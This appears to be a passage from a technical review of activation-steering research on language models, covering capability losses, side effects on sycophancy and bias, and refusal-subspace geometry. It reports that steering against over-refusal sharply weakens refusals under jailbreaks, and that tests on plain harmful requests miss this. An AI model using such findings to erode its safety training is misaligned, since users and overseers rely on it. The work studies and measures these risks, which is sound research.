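Steering changed some scores on ETHICS, a set of five tests of moral judgement, more than it changed the average. With the emotional vector at −5, the average fell by only 2.7 points, but the score for commonsense morality fell from 70.8% to 58.6%. At +5, commonsense morality improved slightly and the score for judging virtues and vices fell by 8.5 points. The duty and justice tests stayed at 49.7% and 50.1% at every strength. Both are yes-or-no tests, so the model was probably giving the same answer to every question, and steering had no room to lower its scores. Without these two tests, the largest average loss, from the consequentialist vector at −5, is 6.6 points instead of 4.0.

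Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, covered more models and used relative steering strength, which makes the results easier to compare. They steered 11 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters along directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and tested them on 2,000 MMLU questions. At a relative strength of 0.2, no model lost more than 2.25 points, and nine of the 11 lost less than one.

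The models diverged at 0.4. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, lost 4.65 and 5.20 points in their worse direction. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 2.85 points in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct lost 0.15 in one and gained 0.40 in the other, both within the noise for 2,000 questions. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct was just as stable, so these results don't show that larger models tolerate steering better. Yu and colleagues also steered each model at the layer where its moral answers responded best, so the models differ in where they were steered as well as in size.

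They then replaced the moral directions with combinations of ten SAE features. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steering with these at a relative strength of 0.2 lowered performance by about 3.4 points in both directions, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 for the original vector. Edits of equal length can do very different amounts of damage in the same model. The comparison slightly favours the original vector, because the features usually changed the moral answers more as well, so a shorter edit might have been enough. In the other three models tested, the features lowered performance by at most 1.3 points.

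Neither experiment shows that these strengths are safe for other tasks. Yu and colleagues edited only the last token of the prompt and read the model's answer from the scores for A, B, C and D at that position, so the model never had to write anything while steered. In Raj's experiment, settings that kept MMLU within a few points often lowered scores much more on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its working while steered. No one has published a similar curve for the moral vectors on a task that requires written working.

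### Side effects on other safety behaviours

Capability benchmarks can also miss changes in how a model treats its users. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B towards one of three targets: fewer hallucinations, less social bias or, as a test of safety training, more willingness to answer harmful requests. They used five steering methods, including CAA and directional ablation, and measured the effects on 17 datasets covering harmfulness, hallucination, bias, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement.

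They summarise the side effects in a score called entanglement, which is the square root of the average squared change over all the datasets outside the target. Because the changes are squared, an unintended improvement counts as much as a deterioration of the same size, and one large change counts for more than several small ones with the same total. If one dataset out of ten moves by 30 points and the rest stay the same, the score is 30/√10, or about 9.5, the same as if all ten had moved by 9.5 points. Despite its name, the score measures only changes in outputs, not whether behaviours share directions inside the model.

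Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever behaviour the researchers targeted. The social tests measure sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits, and trying to keep the user talking. The most affected category had an average entanglement of more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% in the other two models. In the worst case, social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Reasoning changed least, with entanglement below 2% throughout.

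That last result may not conflict with the losses on GSM8K, because the tests are very different. Siu and colleagues measured reasoning with multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and from GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Small models probably do little better than guessing on GPQA, so their scores can't fall far. For the social tests, the models wrote free-form answers and GPT-4o graded them. Part of the gap between stable reasoning and unstable social behaviour could therefore come from the format, since a free-form answer can change in many more ways than a choice between four letters, and grading it adds errors.

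Some side effects of steering differed between models. Steering to reduce hallucinations that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering models to answer harmful requests greatly worsened Llama's scores on explicit bias but barely changed Qwen's. It also made both models less likely to distort an opinion when rephrasing it.

Side effects also vary with the steering method. Siu and colleagues used both CAA and a method based on principal components to stop Llama 3.1 8B from making unsupported factual claims. Both worked, but CAA made the model contradict supplied texts more often, while the other method made it do so less often. Since the target behaviour and model were the same, the side effect must depend at least partly on which vector the researcher finds and how the method applies it, rather than on the behaviour alone.

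All these figures describe edits that had passed a screening test. Following Arditi and colleagues, the team discarded directions that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this test, entanglement rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. The screening seems to remove much of the damage, but some remains, including the changes in social behaviour.

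### Less over-refusal, weaker refusal

Steering towards a harmless goal can also weaken a model's safety training. Goyal and Daumé wanted to reduce over-refusal, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They distinguish three kinds of specificity that such an edit should have. General specificity means the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it preserves closely related behaviour, here the refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means it also preserves that related behaviour under unusual or adversarial conditions, here jailbreaks.

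The study tested five methods on four models. To give the model's safety the best chance of surviving steering, it built the vectors from examples of good behaviour that included refusals of harmful requests. It also used the layer and strength that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones. The table shows the unsteered score, then the steered score, for the simplest method, which uses the difference between average activations. A guard model judged whether each answer to a harmful request was safe.

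| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 45% → 50% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 19% → 18% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 31% → 32% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 0% → 0% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

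The most worrying result is in the last column. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 5 and 30 percentage points, while safety on plain harmful requests never fell by more than 10 points and sometimes rose. A developer who checked only plain requests could easily conclude that the edit was harmless. As in Raj's experiment, the edit mostly preserved the property that the researchers protected when choosing it, but made a related, unprotected property much worse.

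Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering largely preserves general abilities, but their evidence for this is weaker. They found no statistically significant loss on MMLU or GSM8K except with one method on Qwen2.5 7B, where MMLU fell by 29 points. However, the non-significant changes include the seven-point fall in the first row of the table, which would have broken even Raj's loosest budget. A test that can't tell a seven-point loss from chance can't rule out the losses that other researchers have measured. Gemma's GSM8K score couldn't have fallen at all, because the model already scored zero by ignoring the required answer format. (With more lenient marking, Goyal and Daumé found that the steered and unsteered versions did about equally well.)

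They explain the weaker defences by pointing out that, in Qwen2.5 7B, harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak had activations close to those of harmless requests. The steering vector pushes the model towards answering requests in that region of activation space, including the disguised ones. This is a reasonable hypothesis rather than an established cause, because the evidence is a plot of two dimensions at one layer.

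One of the five methods tries to prevent such side effects by estimating one direction for over-refusal and another for the refusal of harmful requests, then making the first orthogonal to the second before using it. The losses under jailbreaks were often smaller than with other methods, but they were still 25 points in Llama 3.1 8B and between 9 and 12 in the other three models. Removing the overlap with a direction estimated from plain harmful requests evidently doesn't protect everything that refusal depends on.

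The problem also occurs with behaviours other than refusal. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training, which is useful when the text is more up to date. The steered models still answered correctly without a text, but irrelevant or misleading text was more likely to change a correct answer.

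## How can a steering vector damage a capability?

Steering could cause the measured losses in three ways. One is functional overlap, where steering refusal, for example, harms arithmetic because the layers that do arithmetic use part of the refusal direction. The edit might also push activations outside the range that occurred in training. Or the vector might capture differences between the contrasting examples other than the target behaviour. Repairing the vector requires knowing the cause, because removing a shared direction won't help if the problem is the size of the edit.

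### Unfamiliar activations and contaminated vectors

Van der Weij and colleagues suggest that almost any departure from a model's usual activations does harm. A reason to expect this is that training does not determine how the model's later layers respond to activations that its earlier layers never produce. This would also explain the damage from Phi-3 Mini's philosophy feature. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) gives the same concern as a reason for activation capping, which edits an activation only when it has drifted too far in an unwanted direction.

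Even when steering starts and ends at activations the model normally produces, it can pass through ones the model doesn't. Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a circle. A straight line from one day to another cuts across the inside of the circle, where no day's activation lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight-line steering with steering along a curved surface fitted to the model's activations, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the surface kept the model's answer probabilities close to those it produces in normal use, while straight-line steering moved them far from those values.

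Steering can also do harm by giving an activation the wrong length for its direction, which the angle between subspaces doesn't measure. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) rescaled steered activations without changing their direction. This hardly changed the target behaviour, but at high steering strengths it changed perplexity a great deal, and a modest increase in length could lower perplexity substantially. Keeping the original length doesn't fully prevent the harm, because two methods that both did so differed widely in perplexity.

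Contamination can come from the answer letters in multiple-choice examples. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured the effect of CAA vectors relative to random vectors of the same length. The mean effect was 4.94 with the original answer letters and 5.49 when the model answered directly, but zero when the researchers reversed the letters. If the vectors had contained only the meaning of the answers, the effect would have stayed the same after the reversal, and if they had contained only the letters, it would have changed sign. The mean of zero suggests that they contained some of each. On MMLU, the letter part could lower a model's score without affecting what it knows.

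Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Unless the model can produce each behaviour in several separate ways, some of the vectors must contain components that the behaviour doesn't need, and those components could still damage other capabilities.

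### The loss from a small edit

A short calculation shows what the damage depends on. Let L be the model's loss on a test question, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. Add αv to the activation at one layer, where v has length 1. For small α, a Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss:

ΔL ≈ α g·v + ½α² vᵀHv

The gradient g is the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the activation, so g·v is the slope in the direction of the push. If g·v is positive, the push makes the correct answer less likely. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives, which are the rates at which each slope changes as each number changes. The curvature along v is vᵀHv, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the push gets longer. Reversing the push changes the sign of g·v but not of vᵀHv.

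Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to the correct answer to a two-option question, and a push raises or lowers that answer's score relative to the other by 1. The loss starts at 0.105, rises to 0.264 if the push favours the wrong answer, and falls to 0.040 if it favours the right one. Over many such questions, with half the pushes going each way, the average loss is 0.152. The first-order effects cancel, so the rise of 0.047 comes almost entirely from the second-order term. Doubling the size of the push raises the average loss by 0.20 from its starting value, a little over four times as much.

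The cancellation assumes that the average gradient over the test's questions is nearly orthogonal to v, meaning that across those questions the push favours the correct answer about as much as it opposes it. There is some reason to expect this. Adding the same vector to every activation has the same effect as changing a constant in the layer. If training had adjusted that constant until no small change to it could lower the average loss on the training data, the average gradient on that data would be zero in every direction. This argument is only approximate, because many models have no such constant and a benchmark isn't a random sample of the training data.

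The assumption fails when the behaviour itself produces wrong answers on the test. A sycophancy vector would lower scores on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, because it makes the model more likely to agree. The loss would then grow in proportion to α even when α is small, and steering in the opposite direction would improve the score.

Steering in both directions separates the slope term from the curvature term, because the slope term cancels when the two losses are averaged. Yu and colleagues' steering lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 2.85 points in one direction and 0.70 in the other. On a rough reading, the curvature accounts for about 1.8 points of each loss, and the slope adds about 1.1 in one direction and subtracts the same amount in the other. Sauter and Schirmer's emotional vector lowered MMLU by an average of 0.45 points at strengths of ±2 and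 2.45 points at ±5, or 5.4 times as much. A quadratic loss would grow by a factor of 6.25, and a loss proportional to strength by 2.5. The factors for their other two vectors are 5.3 and 3.8. These ratios are uncertain because the losses are small, and accuracy is only a rough stand-in for L, but the losses do grow faster than the strength.

If we measure disruption instead of damage, the first term disappears without any assumption. KL divergence measures how far the steered model's next-word probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero without steering and can't be negative, so its slope there must be zero. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows that the leading term of the divergence is half the variance of the changes that steering makes to the words' scores, weighted by the words' original probabilities. Edits of the same size can therefore disrupt a model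 by very different amounts. But these results hold only for small edits, and the same paper notes that the formula is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true divergence. *FishBack* (2026) derives a radius within which the approximation is reliable.

For an activation of 4,096 numbers, H has nearly 17 million entries, too many to compute in practice. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) estimates only the directions of greatest and least curvature, by making small changes to the steering vector and measuring how the gradient changes. Its Hessian describes the loss on the target behaviour, but the same calculation on a capability test would find the directions a developer should avoid.

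### Linear gains and quadratic losses

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) argues that as steering gets stronger, alignment improves linearly and helpfulness falls quadratically. The paper measures alignment as the probability of a desired response minus that of an undesired one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly.

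The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that the edits change the activation at the last layer in proportion to the steering strength. The second is that this change raises the score of every desired answer relative to every undesired one, by at least a fixed margin per unit of change. The third is that, on unrelated questions, the change moves the scores of the most likely answers at random, without favouring the correct one.

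Given the first two, alignment at strength α is at least

tanh(kα + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the alignment score without steering and k grows with the margin. The curve is S-shaped, close to a straight line in the middle and flat near 1. A model that starts close to −1 needs a fairly strong push before anything happens.

The random changes lead to an upper limit on the probability P of a correct answer:

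P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a · (1 + ½b²α²))

Here P₀ is the probability without steering, b reflects the size of the random changes per unit of strength, and a, between 0 and 1, allows for slack in the limit. With P₀ = 0.9, b = 0.5 and no slack (a = 1), the limit is 0.889 at a strength of 1, 0.857 at 2 and 0.75 at 4. Going from 1 to 2 nearly quadruples the drop from 0.9. If gains grow linearly with strength and losses grow quadratically, halving the strength halves the gain but cuts the loss by three-quarters, so weaker steering gains more relative to what it loses.

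However, an upper limit on helpfulness can't guarantee that weak steering reduces helpfulness only slightly, because the true value may be anywhere below the limit. The theorem also doesn't always imply a loss. Wolf and colleagues found that a was at most 0.5. Using 0.5 in the example raises the limit without steering to 0.947, and the limit stays above the model's actual helpfulness of 0.9 until the steering strength reaches about 2.8. The case that weak steering does little damage therefore depends more on the third assumption and the experiments than on the theorem.

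In the main experiments, the researchers steered Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and its chat version towards them. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive, while the probability of correct answers in three MMLU subjects fell only moderately. Scores on a coding test also peaked near zero strength and fell along a similar curve. To check the third assumption, the researchers looked at how steering changed the scores of the ten most likely tokens for each question, relative to the correct answer's score. These changes were roughly normally distributed, and their spread grew in proportion to the strength.

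The theory predicts the shapes of the curves better than their steepness. The measured changes in token scores imply a b between 0.1 and 0.4, but fitting the MMLU curves required values between 0.33 and 0.66. The gap is wider for alignment, where measurements at the last layer gave slopes of 0.1 to 0.4 but fitting the behaviour curves required slopes of 0.5 to 3.

Random changes in this sense can still follow a pattern. For example, a vector might raise the score of the letter C by the same amount on every MMLU question. C is correct only about a quarter of the time, so the push doesn't systematically favour right or wrong answers, and a strong enough one lowers accuracy to about 25%. Phi-3 Mini's tendency to answer C under refusal steering could be damage of this kind, with the knowledge intact, but a quadratic loss curve would look the same if the knowledge were damaged.

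The result also helps explain why hard tests can hide damage. Random changes pull the average probability of a correct answer towards chance, so they can raise it on questions the model usually gets wrong. In the two-option example, if the model started at 30% instead of 90%, equal pushes in each direction would raise the average to about 34%.

### When can the shared part be removed?

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements from a model. Suppose the activation has 4,096 dimensions and a capability depends on a 400-dimensional subspace C. Movement within C raises the loss equally in every direction, and movement outside it has no effect. Then H = cP_C, where P_C projects a vector onto C and c is the curvature there. If the first term averages to zero, the loss is

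ΔL ≈ ½α²c × (overlap between v and C)

using the squared-cosine score for overlap. A random vector has an expected overlap of 400/4,096, or about 0.098. A behaviour vector with an overlap of 0.5 therefore does about five times as much damage at the same strength.

Now remove the part of v that lies in C. The remaining vector does no damage at all in this model, but the behaviour may weaken. How much depends on what the later layers read when they produce the behaviour:

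| What the behaviour depends on | Effect left after removing C | Strength needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part of v outside C | All | Unchanged |
| The whole of v | Half | Double |
| Only the part of v inside C | None | No strength is enough |

The top row illustrates contamination. The shared half of the vector never contributed to the behaviour, so removing it doesn't weaken the effect. The middle row illustrates partial overlap, where the developer loses half the effect but can restore it by doubling the projected vector. If the result in the bottom row holds for every direction that produces the behaviour, it is containment, and she can't work around it. All three cases have an overlap of 0.5, so she can't distinguish them by measuring the angle.

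Doubling the vector is harmless only if movement outside C does no damage. Suppose movement in every direction also does some damage, set by e, as it might if any large edit produced unfamiliar activations, so that H = cP_C + eI. The original vector then does damage of ½α²(0.5c + e). The doubled replacement has twice the squared length of the original, and does damage of ½α²(2e). Removing the shared part therefore reduces the damage only if e is less than c/2. With an overlap of 0.9, removal leaves a tenth of the effect, so what remains has to be made ten times as long, and e must be below c/10.

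If both kinds of damage occur, shrinking the shared part is better than deleting it. For example, when e is exactly c/2, deleting the shared part does as much damage as leaving it alone. Halving it and multiplying the rest of the vector by 1.5 produces the full effect with a quarter less damage.

### The activation manifold

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, develop the idea of unfamiliar activations into a formula. They assume that normal activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that the later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that surface. Steering moves the activation along a straight line. The validity of the result, between 0 and 1, is

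D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/w)^(−p)

where α₀ is the strength at which the line meets the surface, and w and p set how quickly validity falls away from that point. Each of the three has one value for positive steering and another for negative.

To test this, Xu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B questions with matched pairs of answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They call how much the model favours one answer over the other its preference. Utility depends on how probable the two answers are together, compared with everything else the model could write. In their account, steering changes preference both directly and through D, but changes utility only through D.

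Averaged over three datasets, the fitted curves account for 98% to 99% of the variation in utility, whether the researchers added a vector or changed the model's weights. Preference rises roughly linearly at first and then levels off, while utility peaks at a steering strength near zero and falls on both sides. A slight push sometimes raises utility, which the formula can fit by setting α₀ away from zero. In the Taylor expansion, the peak would also move away from zero if the first term did not average out.

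But a good fit is weak evidence for the manifold. The utility curve has up to eight adjustable parameters, enough to follow most smooth curves with a single peak. Close to α₀, the curve is a parabola, which functional overlap also predicts. The researchers didn't measure distance from a manifold. They also assumed that the steering direction is nearly orthogonal to the direction for utility, which rules out the most direct form of overlap. The formula improves on the expansion mainly at high strengths, where its predicted utility levels off instead of falling without limit.

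Utility also does not directly measure capability. If steering leads the model to write an equally good review in different words, the two reference answers become less likely and utility falls. The experiments covered traits and styles but left complex reasoning and safety-critical content largely untested.

Random vectors offer a sharper test. In a space of thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a random vector points away from any low-dimensional surface, while a vector built from real activations should stay closer to it. If distance alone determined the damage, random vectors would do at least as much harm as learned ones of the same length. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports the opposite. Its researchers steered a model against fabrication with a learned vector and with six random ones, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

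| Strength | Learned vector | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.23 | 4.86–4.90 |
| −1.0 | 7.28 | 5.12–5.21 |
| −1.5 | 13.85 | 5.67–5.85 |

The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, so these figures give a rough estimate of curvature. Between strengths of 0.5 and 1, the loss rises by 0.33 for the learned vector and 0.06 for the random ones. Between 1 and 1.5, it rises by 0.64 and 0.11. For vectors of equal length, the curvature is about six times as great along the learned direction as along the random ones. Both curves are slightly steeper than a quadratic. Vectors taken from the response instead of the end of the prompt raised perplexity dramatically but steered less effectively, so the extra damage wasn't simply a result of stronger steering.

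The manifold account can still be correct despite this result if some departures from the surface matter much more than others. The damage would then depend on which changes the later layers respond to, making the account hard to distinguish from functional overlap. One set of perplexity scores can't settle the question for reasoning or arithmetic, and a vector related to fabrication may have a particular effect on how well the model predicts encyclopaedia articles.

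### Why one vector affects prompts differently

Both g and H describe averages over many questions, so they can be misleading about any one question. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose a geometry for the differences between prompts. For each prompt, they compare the model's activations with and without an added instruction to express the target concept. In their geometry, the line between the two activations is the axis of a cylinder and the best path for steering that prompt. A steering vector averaged over other examples will have a part along this axis and a part at right angles to it.

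According to the hypothesis, the part at right angles makes the output less coherent, and it can help or hinder the concept depending on which way it points. The helpful directions, called sensitive sectors, differ between prompts. Gao and colleagues prove that if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, nobody can reliably work out these sectors from the axis and the steering vector alone, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis.

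The researchers tested 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat, gradually shrinking the off-axis part of the steering vector, which is at right angles to each prompt's axis. As this part shrank, both the concept and corrupted output appeared only at higher strengths. Outputs were most stable when the researchers removed it completely. This suggests that the off-axis part contributes to both the behaviour and the damage, so removing it would also weaken the behaviour. But the researchers kept the on-axis part fixed, so shrinking the rest also made the whole edit shorter. Under any of the three mechanisms, a shorter edit should raise the strength at which both effects appear. A comparison at equal length, or at the strength where the concept appears equally often, would be more informative.

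The evidence that prompts differ in their response to steering is stronger. The similarity of two prompts' axes was uncorrelated with the similarity of the steering strengths they needed before the concept appeared (the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero). On a capability test, a push with no average effect could therefore still make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. The experiment measured gibberish rather than wrong answers, and it did not cover multi-step mathematics or long reasoning.

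### What would tell the mechanisms apart?

The mechanisms can operate together. A contaminated vector does its damage through one of the others, because its accidental part must either change something the capability uses or make the activation unlike those the model normally produces. The mechanisms should still produce different results in three tests. The test with random vectors requires capability scores for those vectors, which Raj's matched controls lack. The projection test compares vectors after rescaling them to produce the same amount of the behaviour.

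| Mechanism | Random vectors of equal size | Projecting out the capability's subspace | Which capabilities fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional overlap | Much less damage than the behaviour vector | Less damage, but the behaviour weakens and needs a stronger push; under containment it disappears | Those that read the shared directions, while others survive |
| Activations outside the training range | Similar damage, or more if distance alone matters | Little benefit, and more damage if the replacement has to be longer | Most of them, starting with those that tolerate the least disturbance |
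| Contaminated vector | Usually less damage | Less damage with little loss of behaviour, if the accidental part lies in that subspace | Those sensitive to the accident, such as answer letters or length; the pattern changes with the examples |

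## Do behaviours and capabilities overlap inside the model, and does overlap predict damage?

Researchers usually look for functional overlap by measuring the angle between two directions in activation space, assuming that directions that point the same way will interfere with each other. They have tested this assumption mostly on pairs of behaviours, such as two kinds of refusal, and much less on a behaviour paired with a capability. The tests on behaviour pairs are still relevant, because if the angle can't predict how much one behaviour disturbs another, there is little reason to trust it to predict damage to arithmetic.

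### Overlap between kinds of refusal

Sharma and colleagues compared five kinds of request that a model might refuse: harmful, deceptive, sexually explicit, in breach of copyright, and against a platform's policies. They used 100 requests of each kind, written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They ran each request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, then took the difference between the two activations at the last token. Every prompt ended with a question about whether the model should comply, and the model had to begin its answer with REFUSE or COMPLY.

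They turned these differences into a subspace for each kind of refusal in four steps:

1. They subtracted the average difference from every individual difference, which leaves only the variation between requests.
2. They pooled all five kinds and found the directions along which the pooled differences vary most. From these they picked the two that best tracked the decision margin, which is the log-probability of REFUSE minus the log-probability of COMPLY.
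3. They removed those two decision directions from every difference, so that two kinds of refusal wouldn't look alike merely because both end in the word REFUSE.
4. For each kind, they kept the two directions along which the remainder varies most. These two directions span a plane.

They then measured the overlap between each pair of planes as the average squared cosine of their principal angles. The table gives this score averaged over all pairs of kinds and the last 12 layers of each model.

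| Model | Overlap without step 3 | Overlap with step 3 | Random planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.0005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.246 | 0.266 | 0.0006 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.0005 |

The overlaps are hundreds of times higher than chance. Sharma and colleagues argue that the shared decision to refuse, which step 3 removes, inflates the overlap. These averages support this only in Llama. In the other two models, removing the decision directions raised the overlap slightly.

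Finding no overlap would have been more surprising, because all five categories are kinds of refusal and the researchers produced all five sets of differences with the same pair of instructions. They repeated the analysis on sycophancy, where the five categories were agreeing with a user about geography, history, maths, science and matters of opinion. In Gemma, the planes for maths and science overlapped at 0.84. Both planes represent kinds of sycophancy, and none of the experiments measured a capability, so the result doesn't show whether sycophancy shares directions with the ability to do maths.

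The planes are also hard to estimate. Each one comes from about 60 requests, because the researchers kept the other 40 for validation and testing. They checked stability by resampling the 60 and estimating the planes again. At the eighth layer from the end, estimates of the same plane had an average overlap of 0.69 in Llama, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral, while planes for different kinds of refusal had average overlaps of 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31. So in Mistral, two different kinds of refusal look about as similar as two estimates of the same kind. Noise in the estimates lowers the measured overlap, so the true overlap between kinds of refusal could be a good deal higher.

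Step 1 also makes these planes less informative about steering, because it subtracts the average difference, which is the steering vector. In the earlier toy example, the differences (0.7, 0.3, 0.9) and (0.5, −0.3, 0.7) averaged to the steering vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting that average leaves (0.1, 0.3, 0.1) and its opposite, which point in very different directions from the steering vector. The planes therefore describe how refusals differ from one request to the next, and they don't necessarily contain the vector a developer would add to make the model refuse.

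### Removing one kind of refusal

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the planes affect the model's decisions by removing one plane from the activations at a single layer and measuring the decision margin on held-out requests of every kind. For this test they used planes estimated without step 3, so a plane could include the decision directions.

On average, removing a plane changed the margin for its own kind of request by 4.06 in Llama, 5.03 in Gemma and 3.11 in Mistral. A change of 4 multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by about 55. The average change for the other four kinds was nearly as large, at 3.71, 4.73 and 2.99. Removing random planes changed the margin by only 0.013 to 0.025.

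The researchers report that the learned planes have effects 147 to 319 times larger than random ones. Those ratios use each plane's effect on its own kind of request. The same figures give similar ratios, roughly 140 to 290, for other kinds. A bigger problem is that the random edits were very small, because a random plane in 4,096 dimensions holds only about 2% of an activation's length, while a learned plane may hold far more. The comparison shows that deleting two arbitrary directions does almost nothing. Raj's controls are a better test of whether direction matters, because they had the same length as the real vectors.

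The next table shows the effects in Gemma 2 9B at the eighth layer from the end. Each row is a plane that the researchers removed. The second column gives the smaller of the two angles between the plane and the decision directions. The other columns show the change in refusal for each kind of request, and negative numbers mean less refusal.

| Plane removed | Angle to decision | Harmful | Copyright | Deceptive | Explicit | Against policy |
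|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | 49.0° | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |
| Copyright | 37.2° | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
| Deceptive | 75.2° | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
| Harmful | 57.2° | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Explicit | 79.7° | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |

Removing the against-policy plane lowers the margin on harmful requests by 6.71, while removing the harmful plane lowers the margin on against-policy requests by only 0.21. No overlap score could have predicted this difference, because the overlap between the two planes (0.22 here) has to be the same in both directions.

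The rows are also nearly constant. Removing the deceptive plane lowers the margin by 7 to 8 whatever the model has been asked. That plane's overlap is 0.69 with the explicit plane and only 0.09 with the harmful plane, yet removing it changes the margin by −7.55 on explicit requests and −6.99 on harmful ones. The researchers found the same pattern with harmful instructions from public test sets. In Gemma, the disinformation and hate planes had an overlap of 0.00, but removing the hate plane changed the margin slightly more on disinformation requests (0.77) than on hate requests (0.69).

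The most likely reason is that all the columns measure the same decision. The model always chooses between REFUSE and COMPLY, so an edit that makes REFUSE more likely will show up on every kind of request. The paper's cross-behaviour effect may be the ordinary effect of the edit, measured on different questions. Arithmetic problems don't end in that decision, so an edit could move the margin by 7 without changing the model's answers to them.

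Sharma and colleagues explain the asymmetry by how close each plane is to the decision directions. They say that overlap determines which behaviours can affect each other, and that planes at smaller angles to those directions have larger effects. The idea is sensible, but it fits their table badly. The copyright plane is closest to the decision directions and has less than half the effect of the deceptive plane, which is one of the furthest away. In Mistral, the deceptive plane is the closest, at 34.9°, and changes the margin by about half a unit, while the explicit plane, at 56.4°, changes it by about 17. For three larger models, of 24 to 70 billion parameters, the paper reports several cases where larger angles went with stronger effects, the reverse of its main claim.

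### How well does an angle predict an effect?

Across all ordered pairs of categories and the last 12 layers, the rank correlation between overlap and the size of the effect was 0.46 in Llama 3 8B, 0.31 in Mistral 7B and 0.16 in Gemma 2 9B. Differences in overlap rank therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in effect rank in Llama and about 3% in Gemma. Among the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B also had positive correlations, but Mistral Small 24B did not follow the pattern.

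Some of the correlation may come from layer depth. For Llama, the paper reports layer averages at four points within those last 12 layers. From lowest to highest, the average overlaps are 0.54, 0.65, 0.73 and 0.77. The average effects on other kinds of request rise in the same order, and are 3.07, 3.95, 3.98 and 4.22. Anything that makes both numbers larger at some layers than at others would produce a correlation, even if overlap had no influence on the effect of one category on another.

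The correlation also depends on how many decision directions the researchers removed before measuring the overlap. In Llama, the ordinary correlation was 0.43 with two removed and 0.02 with four removed, although the average overlap barely changed (0.67 and 0.63). Sharma and colleagues regard four as too many, because the first one or two directions carry nearly all the decision-related variation. Another possible explanation is that overlap predicted the effects mainly because the planes still contained traces of the decision.

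They also came close to directly testing whether the shared part of two planes carries the side effect. For some pairs, they split the planes into shared directions and a remainder, and removed each separately. In Llama, removing the direction shared by deceptive and explicit requests raised the margin by 0.88 for one and 0.91 for the other. Removing the remainder of the explicit plane raised it by 2.67 and 2.64, which is about three times as much and almost equal for both kinds. Most of the side effect in this pair therefore came from outside the shared direction. The researchers interpret their decomposition as evidence that shared directions often carry the side effects, which may be true for other pairs.

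Raj ran a cleaner test, using actual steering vectors and behaviours that are less alike. The seven behaviours from the capability tests form 42 ordered pairs. For each pair, in each of four models and at seven depths, Raj steered with the first behaviour's vector at a relative strength of 0.2 and measured the change in the second behaviour. This gave 1,176 measurements of what Raj calls transfer, each paired with the cosine between the two behaviours' vectors.

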